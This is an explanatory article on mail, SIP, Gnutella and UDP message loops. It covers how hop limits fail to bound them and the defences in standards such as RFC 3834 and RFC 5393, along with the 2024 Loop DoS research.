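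*Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2008), the standard known as RFC 5321, recommends a high threshold, normally at least 100 "Received" lines. The 2025 draft revision keeps that figure. The IETF has approved the revision as an Internet Standard, according to its *Protocol Action* notice.

Ordinary mail can make many hops. In 2023 a user of the mail program Exim found a message from IBM with 29 Received lines, all apparently legitimate. Dukhovni (2023), in *Re: suspected mail loop - Not*, asked whether it had gone through mailing lists and then a forwarding address, such as one for a university's alumni. SparkPost's *mail loop*, a manual page for another mail server, gives a default limit of 20, which would have stopped this message.

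Counting Received lines works only if servers leave them in place. Klensin notes that the lines can reveal the names of machines inside an organisation, which gives some administrators a reason to remove them. According to a Cisco support page, the company's email security appliance halts a message at 100 Received lines but also lets administrators delete the lines, and deleting them is a common cause of runaway loops.

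Forwarding loops can also start when a system sends mail to the wrong address. Besides its header, an email has an envelope, which contains the return and recipient addresses that one server gives the next. The envelope of a mailing-list message contains an individual subscriber's address, while the "To" line in the header usually contains the list's address. The 2025 draft warns about gateways to other mail systems that read only the header and therefore send the message back to the list.

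### Why the count does not stop two responders

The hop count starts again with every reply, because each reply has a new header. If two vacation programs answer each other and every notice passes through three servers, even the thousandth notice arrives with only three Received lines. Any hop limit low enough to stop the exchange would also block ordinary mail.

Moore's 2004 recommendations, RFC 3834, address this kind of loop. They cover three types of automatic responder. Personal responders reply for one person. Group responders, such as a virus scanner that tells senders it has blocked their mail, reply for many people. Service responders, such as a calendar that accepts appointments by email, exist to answer requests. Most of the rules are recommendations that a programmer can set aside for a good reason, but a few are absolute.

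### The rules and the loops they break

Moore's origin marker is the Auto-Submitted header field. A responder should set it to "auto-replied" in every reply, and should not answer a message in which the field has any value except "no". If one program writes the marker and the other checks it, a reply loop ends at the first marked reply.

A program that sends mail on its own schedule uses the value "auto-generated" instead, which keeps out-of-office responders from replying to routine reports and alerts. Checkmk's *email notifications set auto submitted headers* describes adding the field to a monitoring program's emails for this purpose. Moore also lets responders begin the subject line with "Auto:" to help human readers, but other programs should not treat the prefix as a marker of automatic mail.

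The return address on the envelope provides a second defence. Servers use it to report failed deliveries, and a sender who doesn't want these reports can leave it empty. Under Moore's rules, a responder must not reply to an empty return address and may leave the address empty on its own replies. Klensin requires an empty return address on every bounce and forbids servers from sending a bounce to an empty address.

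Empty return addresses prevent loops between automatic responders and mail servers. If a vacation program replies to someone whose account has closed, that person's mail server may return a bounce. A poorly designed program would reply to the bounce, and if that reply also failed, it would receive another. An empty return address on the bounce gives the program no address to reply to. If the vacation reply itself had an empty return address, the server would not send a bounce.

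Engineers have disagreed about whether automatic replies should use the empty return address. Klensin recommends a valid return address unless a standard requires an empty one. Moore permits the empty address for automatic replies but does not require it, and offers as an alternative a special address that never replies automatically. When Tony Finch objected to wider use of the empty address during work on Klensin's standard, Arnt (2008), in *Re: I-D Action*, answered that the existing standard did not forbid other uses and that Moore's rules had added one.

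Forwarders have to keep the return address empty for the protection to work. Ned (2007) reported in *Re: 2821bis and address rewriting* that some had replaced it with an ordinary address, causing "meltdowns" for customers. The looping messages usually kept getting larger, and in many cases their number grew geometrically. Ned proposed a rule against adding a return address when forwarding a message that has an empty one, and Klensin's standard includes such a rule. Moore's advice not to copy much of the incoming message into a reply would also limit the growth in size.

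Under a third rule, personal and group responders should not send the same absence notice to the same sender more than once in several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default. This breaks a loop even if the other program ignores every rule. However, the rule covers "the same response", so it is unclear how it applies to a program that writes new text each time, as an AI agent that uses email may do.

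To prevent loops through a mailing list, like the one at RIPE, Moore recommends that a responder send an absence notice only if the incoming message names the recipient in a field such as "To" or "Cc". List mail usually names the list instead, so the responder sends no notice. People often have several addresses that deliver to one mailbox, so the responder should let them enter all of their addresses.

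Personal and group responders should reply only to the return address on the envelope, which the receiving server copies into the Return-Path field. The Reply-To field is riskier because the sender may have filled it with the address of a whole mailing list, expecting only people to answer. If the Return-Path field is missing, the responder should not guess where to reply.

Moore's last main precaution is to send each automatic reply to only one address. If every responder wrote to two others, the tenth round alone would contain 1,024 messages. Sending to one address keeps the messages from multiplying, though it does not end a loop.

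### Two absent colleagues

Suppose Ann writes to Ben and then switches on her absence notice. Ben is already away, so his program answers her. If both programs follow the rules, Ben's notice is marked as automatic and has an empty return address, so Ann's program does not reply to it. Ann gets one useful notice and the exchange ends.

If Ben's program omits the marker but still leaves the return address empty, Ann's program has nowhere to reply, and the exchange again ends after one notice. If Ben's program omits the marker and gives his ordinary address as the return address, his notice looks like a personal message and Ann's program answers it. Her notice has the marker, so Ben's program stops there if it checks incoming mail for one. If it ignores all the rules, it answers Ann a second time, but Ann's program sends nothing more because it has already written to Ben that week.

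If neither program marks its notices as automatic or sends them with an empty return address, both notices look like personal mail. Ben's program answers Ann, and Ann's program answers Ben. Ben's program then has a record of answering Ann, so it doesn't reply again.

| What the two programs do | What ends the exchange | Automatic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow every rule | The marker on Ben's notice | 1 |
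| Ben's omits the marker but leaves the return address empty | The empty return address | 1 |
| Ben's omits the marker and uses his ordinary address, but checks incoming mail | The marker on Ann's notice | 2 |
| Ben's ignores every rule, Ann's follows them all | Ann's reply memory | 3 |
| Neither uses the marker or an empty address, both have a memory | Ben's reply memory | 2 |
| Neither uses the marker, an empty address or a memory | Nothing in the rules | No limit |

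Two absence-notice programs replying to each other at a rate of one notice a minute would exchange 3,780 notices between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday. *Problems with automatic ("answering machine") mail responders* (dm, 1985) tells a similar story from the early ARPANET. Somebody added an absence notice to a mail system and went on holiday. A correspondent copied the idea, wrote to say so, and left as well. The two programs answered each other until one of the machines ran out of disk space.

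An autoresponder must keep an address on record for longer than a notice and its answer take to arrive. Rebel Networks' *is it possible to cause a loop with email autoresponders*, a hosting company's help page, describes responders that keep an address for only one hour. That is enough when mail arrives within seconds. On UUCP, an older network that dm also mentions, machines connected only once every few hours, so each responder's record of the other would have expired before the next notice arrived. Modern mail can also be late, as Klensin advises servers to keep trying to deliver a message for at least four to five days. Moore's seven-day period is long enough for one such delay but not for two in a row.

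A program that remembers whom it has answered must also be able to recognise them. If Ben's program were a customer-service system that used a new return address for every case, Ann's program could treat each message as mail from somebody new. The marker or an empty return address would then be needed to end the exchange.

### Help desks

Moore's seven-day rule does not apply to service responders, because a customer may send a help desk three requests in a week and expect an acknowledgement of each.

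A vacation program can end a loop with a help desk by remembering whom it has already answered. *Autoresponders – a loop* (2008) describes how a help-desk program called RT sent several people a copy of a message about a resolved request. One recipient had an automatic absence notice, and RT opened a new request from its text. If RT acknowledged the new request and the vacation program didn't remember its earlier reply, the acknowledgement would trigger another notice.

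Two help desks emailing each other have less protection against loops, because the rules do not require either one to keep a record of earlier replies. The Oracle user forum post *looping email autoresponder* describes a company whose program acknowledged an inquiry and promised to be in touch shortly. The customer's program replied with much the same promise. Every reply opened a new support case, which staff had to close by hand. After 45 minutes, the software's support line could suggest only that this might be a defect.

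### Older labels and Microsoft's field

Many programs used other labels before Moore's marker existed, most commonly Precedence, a field with values such as "bulk", "junk" and "list". It never became standard and programs interpreted it differently, so Moore did not recommend any particular use of it. He did allow responders to add it to replies, in the hope that older programs would recognise it. His example vacation program ignores mail with any of the three values.

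Mailing-list software also adds fields whose names begin with "List-" to identify mail sent through a list. A person may well have written that mail. It makes sense for a vacation program to ignore it, but a service that takes requests from list members might need to answer it.

Microsoft's X-Auto-Response-Suppress field lets the sender name the kinds of automatic response to hold back. Microsoft's *Auto Response Suppress* lists six values, including "OOF" for out-of-office notices, "AutoReply" for other automatic replies and "NDR" for reports of failed delivery. A sender can combine several values or, according to Microsoft's *Suppression of Automatic Replies*, write "All". The sender of a newsletter can therefore ask not to receive out-of-office notices while still allowing reports of failed delivery. The Auto-Submitted field does not offer this choice because it only identifies a message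 as automatic.

Because several labels are in use, a sender may need more than one. *X-Auto-Response-Suppress header* (George, 2012) quotes a message in which David F. Skoll complained that Microsoft's software ignored both Precedence and the List- fields and sent absence notices to mailing list owners. He set up a filter to add Microsoft's "OOF" value to all his list mail. Checkmk's developers put both Auto-Submitted and Microsoft's field in their alerts.

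### How often loops still happen

Evidence on how widely programmers follow the rules consists mostly of incidents and opinions. In *My out of office* (SanfordWhiteman and Dan_Stevens_, 2016), a discussion on an Adobe user forum, SanfordWhiteman judged endless loops "almost nonexistent" because of the combination of old labels, companies' own methods and Moore's rules. He thought an exchange of two replies could still occur. His view fits the example of Ann and Ben, in which an exchange becomes endless only if several things fail at once, but it is one forum member's impression and he gave no figures.

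The RIPE incident of August 2022 shows that several failures can still coincide. The responder answered list mail and its own notice. It also had no waiting period between replies and started only on the day its owner returned to work, as González Berdasco pointed out. The messages stayed within one organisation, so there was probably little delay between rounds. If the program had checked whether list mail named its owner, it would usually not have replied. Even without that check, keeping a seven-day record of the addresses it had answered would probably have stopped it after a few notices. The owner apologised the same day, in Davies (2022), *Apologies for spam*, and said the messages had been removed from the archives.

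A list's members or a company's staff notice such loops because they receive the copies. Loops that end after two or three messages rarely attract attention, so reported incidents reveal little about how many programs omit or ignore the marker.

### Forged addresses

Moore acknowledged that his rules cannot entirely prevent attacks, because senders can easily forge email addresses. An attacker can write to a responder using somebody else's return address, and the responder will send its answer to that person. Reply memory limits how much one responder sends to one victim, but responders don't share this memory. If the attacker writes to a thousand responders, the victim can still receive a thousand notices.

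An attacker can also start an exchange between two services with no previous contact by sending a request to one and forging the other's address as the return address. If the first service marks its reply as automatic and the second checks for the marker, the exchange ends there. To keep a loop going, the attacker needs two services that do not follow these rules.

To limit the damage, Moore also said that service responders should return no more than a few kilobytes unless they know that the owner of the address authorised the request. Personal and group responders may refuse to answer anyone except known or trusted correspondents. Klensin thought that ordinary email could not be authenticated in transit between servers, and that only methods such as digital signatures on the message itself offered real security.

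### When a machine is supposed to answer

Some services need replies from other programs. Moore's list of responders includes information services that accept messages from software, and he allows a responder to request replies at its own address or that of another responder. A responder that does this "MUST prevent mail loops and sorcerer's apprentice mode". Moore makes this an absolute requirement but does not give a method for meeting it.

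His other rules offer little help here. Suppose two calendar programs are arranging a meeting by email. The first proposes Tuesday, and the second replies that only Wednesday is free. If the first follows the usual rule on Auto-Submitted, it ignores the reply and the meeting never gets a date. If the programs exempt each other from that rule, they can go on rejecting each other's proposals indefinitely. Refusing to answer the same sender twice in seven days would also block legitimate answers, and the count of Received fields restarts with every new message.

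The calendars could stop after a fixed number of proposals or carry a counter from each reply to the next, but Moore defines neither method. He says a reply should identify the message it answers, which helps mail programs group a conversation, but he does not ask responders to use this information to detect loops.

The Auto-Submitted field allows additional parameters. The IETF can define standard ones, and parties that agree among themselves can experiment with names beginning "x-". Two calendar developers could use such a parameter to count the automatic replies so far, and another might mark messages between AI agents. Both programs would have to support the parameter, since Moore allows other software to ignore any parameter in the field.

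## Internet call forking: when a hop limit does not bound the total

Moore's rule that an automatic email reply should go to only one address keeps replies from multiplying. Internet telephony can't adopt the same rule, because people want one call to ring several phones. Many of these calls use the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002), the protocol's main standard, describes how a phone registers its current location under its owner's public address. A caller's phone sends a request to that address, and forwarders called proxies pass it on. If the owner has registered a phone at home and another at the office, a proxy can send a copy of the request to both at once, which is called forking.

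Each request has a hop limit in its Max-Forwards header field, and a request that runs out of hops gets an error. Rosenberg recommends a starting value of 70, which is meant to be enough for any SIP network without loops. The 2002 standard relied so heavily on this limit that it made loop detection optional, although the previous version had included it. That was reasonable for a request that each proxy sends to only one place, since a loop then causes at most 70 forwards.

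### How one call becomes 2^71 requests

*Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008), the standard RFC 5393, describes what happens when forks lead back to each other. An attacker opens two accounts at each of two providers. Each address at one provider forwards calls to both addresses at the other. A call to any of the four addresses becomes two requests, then four, then eight. None reaches a phone, so the number keeps doubling until the hop limit runs out.

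Let b be the fan-out, the number of copies that each proxy makes, and h the starting hop limit. After k forwards there are b^k requests, so the total, including the original, is

1 + b + b^2 + … + b^h = (b^(h + 1) − 1) / (b − 1)

for any b above 1. Without forking, b is 1 and the total is h + 1.

| Starting hop limit | Total without forking | Total with a fan-out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 63 |
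| 10 | 11 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 21 | 2,097,151 |
| 70 | 71 | 2^71 − 1, or about 2.4 × 10^21 |

The last figure matches the total that Sparks and colleagues give. They add that an attacker needs only one account if its address has two registrations that both point back to that address, with meaningless labels added so that the server treats them as different. The attacker can also add, at each fork, a registration that points to a victim, who then receives a share of the traffic from every address involved.

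A lower hop limit would help, but keeping the total under a thousand requires a limit as low as 8. Sparks and colleagues rejected a lower limit because it might stop existing networks from working. They also doubted that providers could rely on suing attackers, since an overloaded server may lose its records and the call that starts the flood may come from an innocent person.

Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks (2005), in *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)*, report that engineers tried a version of the attack with six proxies at a testing event. Two proxies dropped out within minutes, and two others occasionally crashed and restarted, rejoining the flood each time. All the proxies capped Max-Forwards at 20, although no specification called for it. After several hours, the engineers estimated that the test would take just under ten days to finish.

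Sparks and colleagues state that the same proxies would have needed 3 trillion years with a hop limit of 70. This appears to be a mistake, because fifty more doublings turn ten days into about 31 trillion years. The lower figure fits a system ten times as fast, which the 2005 draft mentioned just before giving the 3 trillion figure.

### Loop detection at the fork

RFC 5393 requires a proxy that forks a request to make sure the request is not looping through it. The recommended method uses SIP's "Via" list, to which every proxy on the path adds an entry. A proxy can't reject every request that already contains its name, because a request can properly visit the same proxy twice. This happens, for example, when Alice forwards her calls to Bob, who has the same provider. Engineers call such a repeat visit a spiral, and the loop detection in the earlier version of SIP wrongly treated it as an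 error.

A forking proxy therefore calculates a short code from the destination address and anything else it used to decide where to send the request, and adds the code to its Via entry. When a request arrives with the proxy's name in the list, the proxy calculates the code again. If the codes match, the proxy would only repeat its earlier decision, so it rejects the request as a loop. A different code means the request is spiralling and can continue.

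In the case with four addresses, this check reduces the number of forwarded requests to 14. The first fork produces two requests. These fork into four, two of which have returned to the starting address and go no further. The other two fork into four, and again two are loops. The last two fork into four, all of them loops, so the total is 2 + 4 + 4 + 4. The check takes little work compared with handling the requests it prevents. Even if a request passes through 70 proxies and each one inspects every Via entry, they make only 2,485 inspections in total.

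However, the list records only the path of one copy. An attacker with ten addresses can make each of them forward to all ten, so copies can visit the addresses in many different orders before returning to one they have already visited. Sparks and colleagues calculate that a single call then causes 9,864,100 forwarded requests, even if every proxy checks for loops. With five addresses, the total is 325.

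### Max-Breadth

To counter this attack, RFC 5393 adds a second number to the request, called Max-Breadth, which limits how many branches can be active at once. The recommended value is 60. A proxy that forks a request divides its Max-Breadth among the copies, and the shares of the active copies may not add up to more than the proxy received. A proxy adds the field if it is missing and lowers any value above its own maximum, so an attacker can't bypass the limit by setting a very high value.

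With a fan-out of two, the first proxy gives each copy 30. The next proxies give each copy 15, and those after them split 15 into 8 and 7. After six levels of forking there are 60 branches, each with an allowance of 1. A proxy that receives a 1 can still try both destinations in turn, by sending the request to one, waiting for a final answer, and then using the same 1 for the other. A proxy that does not wait returns an error, from which the caller can infer that the search was incomplete.

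In the attack with ten addresses, the first proxy gives each of its ten copies an allowance of 6. The next proxy also has ten destinations but can contact only six at once, so it holds back the other four until some of the first six have answered.

Max-Breadth spreads the requests over time, so that operators can notice the attack and disable the addresses. It does not reduce the total, because each finished branch returns its share for another to use. The ten addresses still produce almost 9.9 million requests. If no proxy checked for loops, the doubling case would still produce 2^71 − 1, which would take about 75,000 years at a billion requests a second. An attacker can respond to Max-Breadth by placing more calls, each with its own allowance of 60. Sparks and colleagues acknowledge that providers may still become overloaded, and write that preventing this form of the attack would need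 further work on the protocol.

### How Gnutella dropped repeats

Gnutella, a file-sharing network that grew quickly in 2000 and 2001, deliberately flooded its members with copies of queries. It had no central index, so a program looking for a file sent a query to all its neighbours. Under the Gnutella Developer Forum's *The Annotated Gnutella Protocol Specification v0.4*, each program that receives a query lowers its hop limit and forwards the query to every neighbour except the one that sent it.

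Gnutella's usual hop limit was 7. If every program had four neighbours, a query could produce 4 copies on the first hop, 12 on the second and 4,372 over all seven. Ripeanu, Foster and Iamnitchi found in *Mapping the Gnutella Network* that more than 95% of pairs of programs were at most seven hops apart, so most queries could reach nearly every program despite the limit. Later programs commonly used a limit of 3, according to documentation from the file-sharing program Shareaza.

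Gnutella also gave each query a random identifier, which every copy kept. Programs remembered the identifiers of recent messages and did not forward the same message twice. This limits the total, because a query that each program forwards only once crosses each connection at most twice, once in each direction. Ripeanu and colleagues estimated that a network of 50,000 programs had 170,000 connections, so one query could cause at most 340,000 transmissions, whatever its hop limit. Even so, they estimated the traffic of such a network at a gigabit per second, not counting the files themselves.

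A program's memory of the messages it has seen works better against forking than SIP's path record, because the program checks every copy against the same memory, whichever route the copy took. If the ten SIP addresses each forwarded a given call only once, they would send 100 requests instead of 9.9 million. But SIP proxies can't safely drop every repeat, since a spiralling call may need to pass through the same proxy again.

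### When a system rewrites the message

Gnutella's specification requires programs to preserve a query's identifier when they forward it. If a program changed the identifier, its neighbours would treat the query as new and forward it again. If the program also reset the hop limit, it would remove the only other protection, and the query could loop through it forever.

SIP networks have had this problem with back-to-back user agents. Such a system answers an incoming request as if it were the phone being called, then places a new call as if it were the caller. The new request may have its hop limit set back to 70 and lack the old Via entries. Kaplan and Pascual (2014), in *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)*, report that this has caused endless loops "numerous times", and that some of them led to service outages. A wrong setting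 usually started the loops, and they continued because the hop limit kept restarting.

Some manufacturers tried to detect these loops by putting an identifier in a field they hoped other systems would leave unchanged, then counting how often it came back. Kaplan and Pascual call such methods brittle. Legitimate calls also fork and spiral, so it is hard to decide how many appearances indicate a loop. Another back-to-back agent on the path may also interfere with the identifier.

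Their standard instead requires these systems to copy Max-Forwards into the new request and lower it, and to copy Max-Breadth as well. This conflicts with the practice of some operators, who reset the numbers for privacy, to hide how many hops a call has made. Manufacturers must follow the rule by default but may let administrators turn it off. Sparks and colleagues had already warned that if two systems in a loop both remove this information, neither can detect the loop. If the requests also fork, Max-Breadth no longer limits even the number of simultaneous branches.

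### Dividing the allowance

Max-Forwards does not limit the total number of hops because each copy of a request receives the whole remaining count. Two copies with 69 hops left can make 138 further hops between them, even if neither forks again. Unless the systems share memory or a running total, a number in the message can limit the total only if they divide it among the copies. The same applies to AI agents that start other agents.

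Suppose a request arrives with an allowance of M and the proxy makes N copies. The proxy uses one unit for each copy and divides the remaining M − N among them. Later proxies do the same with their shares. Every copy uses one unit and no proxy creates new units, so the original request can never cause more than M copies. A proxy with fewer units than destinations must leave some destinations out.

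Lawrence and colleagues proposed dividing Max-Forwards in this way, giving each copy M/N − 1, where M is the incoming value and N is the number of copies. With a fan-out of two, a request that starts at 70 becomes two copies with 34 each, then four with 16, eight with 7, sixteen with 2 and thirty-two with 0. The total is 62 copies rather than 70 because rounding down loses eight units. But the draft also let a proxy with too few units for all its destinations send a copy to each with a value of 1. This exception would have undone the limit, because in a doubling loop each of those copies would produce two more, without end.

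Dividing the hop allowance among copies of a request makes it run out sooner along each path. Lawrence and colleagues estimated that requests would reach about six hops if every proxy made two copies, and three hops if every proxy made three. RFC 5393 left Max-Forwards undivided. Sparks and colleagues also considered a version of Max-Breadth in which finished branches would not return their shares, but rejected it because they expected it to break existing services. They calculated that this version would allow at most 60 transactions per call. Since each of the 60 branches could still make 70 hops, up to 4,200 requests could be forwarded.

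For a doubling loop without loop detection, the choices compare as follows:

| Limit | Most copies | Longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Forwards of 70, undivided | about 2.4 × 10^21 | 70 forwards |
| The same, with a Max-Breadth of 60 | about 2.4 × 10^21, spread over time | 70 forwards |
| The same, but finished branches don't return their shares | 4,200 | 70 forwards |
| Max-Forwards of 70, divided without the exception | 62 | 5 forwards |

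The loss of reach would be smaller in ordinary use, because most SIP networks fork a call at only one or two proxies. After two forks, each into two copies, a starting value of 70 leaves each copy about 17 hops. A proxy can also divide the allowance unevenly. For example, it can give a copy going straight to its own voicemail server only the few hops that copy needs and leave the rest for the others.

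## Servers that answer each other's error messages

The hop count for Internet packets starts over with every reply, as it does in email, so two servers can keep answering each other without any packet running out of hops.

Suppose ten routers lie between servers A and B, and both servers start their packets at 64:

| Message | Sender | Counter at departure | Counter on arrival | Routers passed since the first message left |
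|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 64 | 54 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 64 | 54 | 20 |
| 3 | A | 64 | 54 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 64 | 54 | 40 |
| 1,000 | B | 64 | 54 | 10,000 |

The thousandth message arrives with the same value on its counter as the first. If A and B were routers passing a single packet back and forth over this route, it would expire on its sixth crossing. Lowering the starting value doesn't help. At 11, every message still arrives with 1 left on the counter, and at 10, no messages arrive, including legitimate requests. *Loop DoS*, an account by the security company Radware of attacks that use such loops, gives the same explanation for why the counter has no effect on them.

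### When two servers form a loop

Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024), in *Loopy Hell(ow)*, searched the live Internet for pairs of servers that would behave this way. They studied services that use UDP, a transport protocol that lets a program send a message without first setting up a connection. A UDP server usually can't tell whether a message's source address is genuine, so an attacker can start a loop between two servers belonging to other people with a single forged message, much as with email responders.

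Write A(m) for the reply that server A sends to a message m, and B(m) for server B's reply. The two servers can loop if there are messages a and b such that

A(b) = a and B(a) = b, and therefore B(A(b)) = b.

In the shortest cycle, A's answer to a message b from B makes B send b again, so that B(A(b)) = b. The cycle can also be longer. B might send a different message the second time and return to b only on the third, so that B(A(B(A(b)))) = b.

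This definition assumes that a server always gives the same reply to the same message. Real replies differ slightly, for example in the time of day they include, but the loop continues as long as each reply is of a kind that the other server answers. The loop ends as soon as either server does not reply, so a loop requires two faulty servers.

### Searching for pairs

The 1.6 million time servers in the study could form 1.3 trillion pairs, far too many to test. Pan and colleagues instead learned how each server responds individually, then worked out which pairs would loop.

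The researchers began with 23 to 30 handwritten test messages for each of three common protocols: DNS, the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which synchronises computer clocks, and the Trivial File Transfer Protocol (TFTP), a simple way to copy files. The tests included error messages that a correct server would ignore. DNS servers returned 327,841 different replies. The researchers grouped these by meaning, ignoring details such as transaction numbers, and kept the 90 groups that each came from more than 10,000 servers. They then sent up to five samples from each group to every server and recorded the kind of reply they received.

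The results formed a graph in which each point is a kind of message. An arrow from X to Y represents all the servers that answer X with Y. If 1,000 servers answer X with Y and 2,000 others answer Y with X, any server in the first set can loop with any in the second, which makes 2 million pairs. If an arrow leads from a kind of message back to itself, any two servers it represents can loop. One such arrow represented about 76,000 time servers, or almost 2.9 billion pairs. The team searched for cycles of up to four arrows.

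Finally, Pan and colleagues took 100 pairs from each cycle and placed a relay between the two servers in each pair. The relay started the exchange, passed on the replies at no more than three packets a second for each address, and cut the exchange off after more than 25 packets. The researchers counted a pair that exceeded 25 packets as a confirmed loop.

### About 296,000 servers

The scans took place from 5 to 10 January 2024 and covered only IPv4. They also included six older protocols, described below.

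| Protocol | Servers that could loop, from the graph | Sampled pairs confirmed | Estimated servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS | 140,334 | 70.1% | 98,374 |
| NTP | 86,469 | 95.2% | 82,318 |
| TFTP | 22,518 | 84.5% | 19,027 |
| Six older protocols | about 123,600 | 78.1% | about 96,500 |

The estimates add up to about 296,000 servers. For each protocol, the team multiplied the number of servers by the share of sampled pairs that passed, giving larger cycles more weight. This probably understates the number of servers, because a pair fails if either server fails. If DNS servers failed independently, a pass rate of 70.1% for pairs would mean that about 84% of the servers, or roughly 117,000, worked. Many of the failures were also unrelated to loop protection. In three DNS cycles, only 16% to 25% of pairs passed, largely because servers had moved to new addresses since the scan. However, the total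 may count a machine twice if it runs two of the services.

The DNS figure is the least certain because most of the DNS addresses belong to loops that censorship equipment seems to cause. When a DNS reply about a blocked website crosses Iran's border, equipment on the route injects a forged reply. Pan and colleagues scanned from outside the country, so two Iranian addresses that appeared to loop might not loop with each other, because traffic between them would never reach the border. But almost any Iranian address might loop with a machine abroad. In three blocks of Iranian addresses, 98.3% returned the forged reply, although only 5.6% were on the team's list of DNS servers. Without the censorship loops, the DNS estimate falls to about 36,800.

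In slides for their conference talk that August, Pan and colleagues raised the DNS figure to about 111,000 and added about 833,000 servers for QUIC, a newer transport protocol that runs over UDP. With QUIC included, the total exceeds a million.

The test for a loop shows only that a pair of servers will exchange more than 25 packets at low speed, not that the exchange will continue for hours. SecurityWeek's *300,000 Systems Vulnerable to New Loop DoS Attack* quotes the researchers' advice that any packet loss ends a loop, since no other message is in circulation to keep it going. If the network loses one packet in a thousand, a loop will last for 1,000 messages on average, or 20 seconds at 20 milliseconds a message. A test of 25 packets would nearly always finish before such a loss occurred.

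Some servers remove even this limit by sending several replies to each message. Pan and colleagues found about 1,900 of them running Chargen, one of the older protocols. Most sent two to nine replies, and a few sent hundreds. In a loop with such a server, the number of messages can grow exponentially, and losing one no longer ends the loop. An attacker can also start many loops at once. In March 2024, CISPA, the German research centre where the three researchers work, said in its statement *Loop DoS* that the researchers knew of no such attack outside the laboratory.

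### Why servers answer errors

Every NTP and TFTP loop in the study consisted of error messages. Each server treats the error it receives as a bad request and replies with another error. The developers of ntpd, a widely used time-server program, fixed a fault of this kind in 2009. According to SecurityWeek, the vulnerable time servers probably run versions from before 2010, which would mean they had gone about 14 years without the fix.

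Some DNS servers replied to a "server failure" message with another one. Others treated replies as queries. A DNS reply repeats the question it answers, so these servers looked the question up again and sent back a second reply.

To prevent these loops, a server must never answer an error message with another error message. A failed exchange then ends after the request and one error message. Email servers likewise do not send a bounce in response to a bounce. Only one of the two servers has to follow the rule, so a corrected server is safe from this kind of loop even if its partner still has the fault.

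Pan and colleagues note that the standards for DNS, NTP and TFTP already have rules against servers replying to errors or to other servers' responses. Many programmers did not follow these rules. The standards are less clear about meaningless input, such as random data, and a programmer may reasonably decide that the sender would like to know about the problem.

The six older protocols cannot use the rule, because they have no error messages and do not distinguish a request from a reply. Under five of their standards, all from 1983, a server answers any message it receives, so two servers that follow these standards exactly will answer each other in a loop. Echo sends the message back, Chargen sends arbitrary characters, and a third protocol sends a quotation.

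The mistake has also appeared in newer software. The vulnerability tracker OffSeq lists a 2025 flaw in ntpd-rs, another time-server program, that let an attacker set off a storm of messages between two servers. Version 1.6.2 fixed it.

### Loops between different protocols

A server can follow the rule only if it recognises error messages, and each protocol has its own format for them. Pan and colleagues produced a loop in their laboratory between a DNS server and a TFTP server, both with ordinary settings. The DNS server could not read a TFTP error, so it returned a DNS error about a malformed request. The TFTP server could not read that either, so it returned another TFTP error.

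A DNS server copies the first 16 bits of a request into its reply because DNS uses them for an identification number, but TFTP uses the same bits for the message type. The DNS server's reply to a TFTP error therefore begins with TFTP's code for an error, followed by an error number that TFTP does not define. In the experiment, the TFTP server responded to the unknown number with another error message. If it had ignored all error messages, the loop would have ended there, but only because the DNS reply happened to look like a TFTP error.

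The team also produced a loop between TFTP and Chargen in the laboratory. They did not look for loops between different protocols on the Internet, because unfamiliar messages might have crashed other people's servers. The estimate of 296,000 therefore covers only loops within a single protocol.

### What each defence costs

The simplest defence is for servers not to reply to error messages, since this behaviour is already in the standards, and Pan and colleagues expect it to stop the vast majority of the loops they found. It is hard to deploy, however. The researchers could not trace about 80% of the vulnerable systems to a particular product. SecurityWeek reports that Broadcom had released a patch for its affected routers, while Microsoft would only consider a future change to Windows and Zyxel would not patch products it no longer supported. The Shadowserver Foundation's *HIGH* (2024) describes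 a daily report that has listed the affected machines on a network for its owner since March 2024. The foundation, which scans the Internet for security problems, also asks recipients to identify the products.

A server can go further and silently drop malformed input, which would have ended the loop between DNS and TFTP. But a programmer whose software sends a faulty request by mistake then gets no explanation and has to guess whether the request was wrong, the server was down or the network lost the packet. Some protocols also need certain error messages to work. Dropping malformed input is easiest to justify for services open to the whole Internet, where anyone can forge an address.

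A rate limit that discards a packet ends a simple loop at once, but one that delays packets leaves the loop running slowly. Some loops run too slowly to reach the limit, because a DNS server may take a long time to look up each answer. An attacker can also restart a loop whenever it stops. A stricter limit would catch more loops but also turn away busy legitimate clients.

A check on port numbers is more precise. A port number identifies the program a message is for. Servers listen on fixed ports, such as 53 for DNS and 123 for NTP, while clients normally use a temporary high number. In a loop, both ends use server ports, so a server or firewall that rejects requests from those ports can stop loops within and between protocols without reading the messages' contents. The *Loop Denial-of-Service (DoS) Report* from Ireland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, recommends accepting only clients that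 use temporary ports. However, some legitimate servers also send requests from server ports. By default, ntpd uses port 123 when it exchanges time with another server as an equal, and some old DNS servers send their own queries from port 53. Administrators have to exempt such servers by address, or the check will block them.

NCSC also recommends filtering out packets with forged source addresses, which attackers need to start a loop. The network the attacker uses has to do this filtering, and its owner gets little direct benefit. Pan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which more than 21% of the networks examined did not filter outgoing packets.

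### Replies that have to shrink

QUIC's designers considered this problem before they finished the protocol. If a QUIC server restarts and loses its record of a connection, it can send a "stateless reset" to tell the other side to stop. A reset is designed to look like an ordinary packet, so a machine that doesn't recognise it may answer with a reset of its own. *Defend against endless Stateless Reset ping-pong* (ianswett, 2018) comments on draft wording that warned of "infinite exchanges" and required each machine to limit its resets, for example by counting those it had sent.

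A proposal in IETF's *Stateless Reset Eternal Ping Pong* (2018) would prevent loops without requiring a machine that has lost its records to keep new ones. The machine could send a reset only if it was smaller than the packet that triggered it. Packet size would then act as a hop limit that carries over from one reply to the next. If a 60-byte packet starts the exchange and no reset can be shorter than 21 bytes, there can be at most 39 resets. The exchange would still end if only one side shrank its replies, as long as the other never sent a reply larger than the packet it was answering. The proposal's author acknowledged that outsiders could recognise resets by their reduced size, which would make them less secret. IETF's later discussion *Increase the odds of a stateless reset?* (2018) describes an exception for machines that keep enough records to avoid looping.

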